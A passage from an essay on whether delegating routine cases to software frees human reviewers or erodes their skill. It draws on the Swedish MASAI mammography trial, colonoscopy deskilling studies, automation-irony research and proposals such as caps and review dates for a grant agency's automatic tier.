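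Delegating easy cases could give reviewers more time for hard ones and also erode the skill they need to judge them. The extra time is available in the first month, while a loss of skill might take years, so a short trial will tend to favour delegation.

### Sweden's mammography trial

The best evidence for delegation comes from breast screening. European programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to this double reading or to a scheme in which software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

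The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening doesn't find and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. The last three rows come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The other results come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

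| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists therefore did 44 per cent fewer readings and found more cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which reproduces the journal's press release, also announces a 12 per cent reduction in interval cancers, which is too strong a claim. There were 82 interval cancers under the new scheme and 93 in the comparison group, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The researchers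 had set out to show that the new scheme was no more than 20 per cent worse, and they did.

The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer were diagnosed in the following two years. Some of the other 65 might have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Later screening rounds should help show how many were of each kind.

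### What the Swedish trial can't show about delegation

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the software never decided a case alone. It removed the second reader and marked suspicious areas on images with scores of 8 or more. Radiologists were supposed to display these marks only after looking at the image themselves. Because the trial tested sorting the mammograms and marking them together, it can't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

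The trial also doesn't show that radiologists spent the time they saved on hard cases. They did fewer readings, but Gommers suggests in the press release that they could use the time for other clinical tasks. That may be a good use of scarce specialists, but the grant agency wants the saved time to go to hard cases.

Radiologists kept making their own decisions about the hard cases. The software labelled 655 mammograms as extra-high risk, and radiologists were told to call these women back unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They called back only 38.9 per cent.

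The trial is least informative about loss of skill because the same 16 radiologists read for both groups. Each rolled a die before a session to decide which group to read for. If working with the software had made them worse at reading without it, results in the group without AI would have been worse, and the software would have looked better by comparison.

Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to full delegation. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, software in place of both radiologists detected about 98 per cent as many cancers as the usual pair. The review advises against combining this result with MASAI's because the trials addressed different questions. Neither trial measured how five years of reading only difficult images affects radiologists.

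### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic case for worrying that delegating easy cases weakens oversight of hard ones. Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote about people who supervise automatic control systems, for example in industrial plants. She argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave operators with the tasks that couldn't be automated, while also expecting them to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

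Operators' skills fade without use, yet they need more skill than usual when the automation fails. They also need to know what the plant has been doing, which people normally learn by running it. Someone who takes over suddenly has to work this out while the problem gets worse. Bainbridge thought the automated plants of her day were relying on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that their successors might not have that knowledge. She found it ironic that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

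The grant agency could have the same problem with its second generation of reviewers. The Allegheny County hotline workers who noticed wrong scores had learned their job before the tool existed, but a reviewer who joins the agency in 2030 may never have decided an ordinary claim.

### Polish doctors with the software switched off

Bainbridge's argument is persuasive, but few studies have measured skill loss. The best known is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy. From then on, the date of each colonoscopy determined whether the software was used.

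Budzyń and colleagues compared only colonoscopies done without the software, 795 from the three months before its introduction and 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A six-point fall is large, but the software may not have caused it. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the clinics could take more patients from the waiting list. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months.

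The study contains some reasons for doubt. With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of colonoscopies, below the 28.4 per cent they found before they had it. Either the software made up for only part of what the doctors had lost, or something else, such as the workload, lowered detection whether it was on or off. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed. The clinics with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, as one would expect if their earlier results were partly luck. Adjusting for patients' age and sex didn't remove the overall fall, but it couldn't correct for fatigue.

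The doctors also still did 47 per cent of their colonoscopies without the software. That is a lot of practice, so if the effect is real, I would call it a change of habit more than a lost skill. Doctors who expect a machine to point things out may search less actively even when it is off.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer the term "skill reallocation". A doctor who spends less effort on spotting growths may spend more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to remove. They consider this safe only if the hospital preserves the skills it needs when the software fails. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues described their own study as a source of hypotheses.

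### What happened in Norway

A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), had a stronger design for one part of the question. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors across 5,013 colonoscopies, performed before they had the AI software, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

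| Doctors | Before | With the software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither they nor the experienced doctors performed significantly better or worse after it was removed than before they had it. But the study was too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a true fall from 28 to about 23 per cent.

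The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were switching between working with and without the software, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may disappear once the software is gone. If so, it could persist at an agency that keeps using its model.

In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report better results among trainee doctors who had learned with the software, but the study included only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one.

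These doctors examined every patient themselves, including the easy cases, and had a machine's help with part of the task. The results are therefore better evidence about the effects of relying on a machine's hints than about the effects of seeing only difficult patients.

### Mistakes that hardly ever occur

People also miss things simply because they are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 images in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12 per cent.

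Laboratory experiments show the same pattern. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which misses rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes one explanation, that people who rarely find anything stop looking sooner. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rarer targets, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

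This research, which opponents of delegation often cite, supports delegation for the review tier. Moving ordinary claims out of the queue raises the share of the remaining claims with a mistake from about 2 to 10 per cent, which should make reviewers more alert. MASAI's designers relied on this effect when they showed radiologists the risk scores, partly so that the radiologists would search harder where cancer was more likely and raise fewer false alarms where it was less likely.

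The danger is in the automatic tier, where an official who checks the monthly sample of payments rarely finds a mistake. She may well stop checking carefully, much as Anthropic's testers stopped fewer dangerous commands late in a session. If she catches a smaller share of the mistakes, the model will seem to have improved.

### The reviewer as crumple zone

When a largely automatic system fails, the blame can land on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over what the system did. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator absorbs blame and protects the technology.

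Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, suddenly flying by hand, stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but automation had given pilots less practice at flying by hand, and the crew had to take over when their instruments were least reliable. Blaming the crash only on pilot error overlooks the role of the people who designed that handover.

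Delegation makes this kind of blame more likely in the grant agency, because reviewers get the claims on which the model does worst. The model alone would make 200 mistakes on the 2,000 high-risk claims. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of them, 80 remain, an error rate of 4 per cent. The automatic tier leaves 16 in 8,000, or 0.2 per cent. A manager who compares the two rates without allowing for the difficulty of the claims will wrongly conclude that people are twenty times as error-prone as the machine.

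Fear of blame can also push reviewers towards agreeing with the system, as it may have done with Kentucky's judges. To counter this, the agency can record who chose the threshold and who set the review time, and ask them to explain the mistakes that follow from their choices. A reviewer who had the file, enough time and the authority to disagree should still answer for her own decision.

### How an automatic tier grows

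The obvious next step for a manager who believes the 0.2 per cent figure is to give the model more claims. If someone proposes several times that the next-safest group of claims no longer needs a reviewer, the reviewers could all be removed without anyone having proposed that outright.

*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* sorts 13,896 mammograms by AI score, including 949 with cancers that radiologists had found at screening. Based on these data, each step could look reasonable if a programme let software clear the lowest-scoring mammograms without a radiologist and then gradually raised the limit.

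| Scores cleared by software | Share of mammograms | Cancers lost, out of 949 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 3 |
| 1 to 3 | 38% | 6 |
| 1 to 5 | 54% | 15 |
| 1 to 7 | 68% | 26 |
| 1 to 9 | 84% | 69 |

The first extension loses three more cancers and the last one loses 43, for about the same number of extra mammograms. A committee that compares each proposal only with the previous step may never ask whether it would have accepted 69 at the start. (The sample contains far more cancers than ordinary screening, so the table shows the pattern and not the number a real programme would lose.)

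The number of cases in a tier can also change without anyone deciding to change it. The developer of the software used in the MASAI trial had calibrated it to give a score of 10 to about a tenth of mammograms, but only 7.2 per cent got that score in the trial. A software update can also change which cases fall in a tier. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1 per cent for the older one. This was an improvement, but the same cut-off now selected different women.

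The range of delegated cases can shrink as well as grow. Canada expanded its visa software from two countries to all visitor-visa applications from abroad in four years, but Utah shortened the list of drugs in its pilot before the first phase had ended, and Kentucky's Supreme Court narrowed automatic release several times.

The agency can detect growth in delegation if it keeps the right records, the simplest of which is the share of claims that the model settles each month. Even a rise of one percentage point a month takes the share from 80 to 92 per cent in a year and cuts the reviewers' queue from 2,000 claims to 800.

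The share of claims settled automatically may rise only because more people are sending simple claims. To check, the agency can run a fixed set of 1,000 old claims through the current system every quarter. If the system would settle 800 of them automatically in January and 860 in December, the rules have become looser. If the number is still 800, the incoming claims have changed. The agency should be able to trace any difference in the test results to a logged threshold change or model update, and should investigate any difference it can't trace.

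Staff numbers matter as much as the share. Reviewing 800 claims at 12 minutes each takes fewer than two full-time reviewers. If the agency lets the other two go, it will have too few reviewers to return to the old threshold, even if an audit shows that it should.

### Ordinary claims in the review queue

One remedy is to keep giving reviewers some ordinary claims. The agency could put its monthly sample of 400 into the normal queue, without showing each claim's tier or whether it has been paid. Each of the four reviewers would get 5 ordinary claims a day along with 25 high-risk ones. They would keep seeing normal payslips, and they would check the sample more attentively because about 8 per cent of the claims in the mixed queue would contain a mistake, instead of 0.2 per cent.

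No experiment described here has tested whether ordinary cases keep reviewers in practice. Researchers have tested a related idea, adding extra targets so that people keep looking, with disappointing results. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting such test images led to no more cancer detections than having two people screen each image. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, an earlier team tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including slower responses and working in pairs. The only one that helped was including short bursts with many targets and telling people how they had done, but it also produced more false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, from 2026, still describes the problem as stubborn.

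van de Sande and colleagues propose regular periods with the software off and separate audits of how well doctors perform with and without it. The audits are sensible, since a hospital that measures only assisted work can't notice that unassisted work is getting worse. The practice periods are a proposal without a trial behind them, and the Polish doctors already worked without the software about half the time.

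### Review dates and a cap

With a fixed review date, like the expiry date in Utah's agreement, the model's authority over a group of claims ends after, say, twelve months unless the agency's head renews it. She should compare the tier with the one the agency first approved, as well as last year's, to avoid the problem in the Norwegian table. Renewal could still become a routine signature.

A cap limits the share of claims that the model may settle. With a cap of 80 per cent, if 8,600 of 10,000 claims qualify for automatic payment, the 600 with the highest risk scores go to reviewers anyway. At 12 minutes each, they take 120 hours, or a full month's work for one reviewer. Some of those reviews will cost more than the mistakes they prevent, but the agency gains an extra trained reviewer and a reason to discuss the cap openly before changing it. If the number of claims doubles, the cap still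 allows the model to settle 16,000, so the agency may also want to limit the number it settles.

Nobody seems to have run a controlled test of review dates or caps. The agency could test mixed queues by giving two reviewers both ordinary and high-risk claims and two others only high-risk claims, then comparing how often each pair catches planted mistakes. After six months, each pair would have seen about 150 planted mistakes, enough to detect a difference of about 15 percentage points. But with only two reviewers in each group, one unusually good reviewer could determine the result, so several agencies would have to run the test together.
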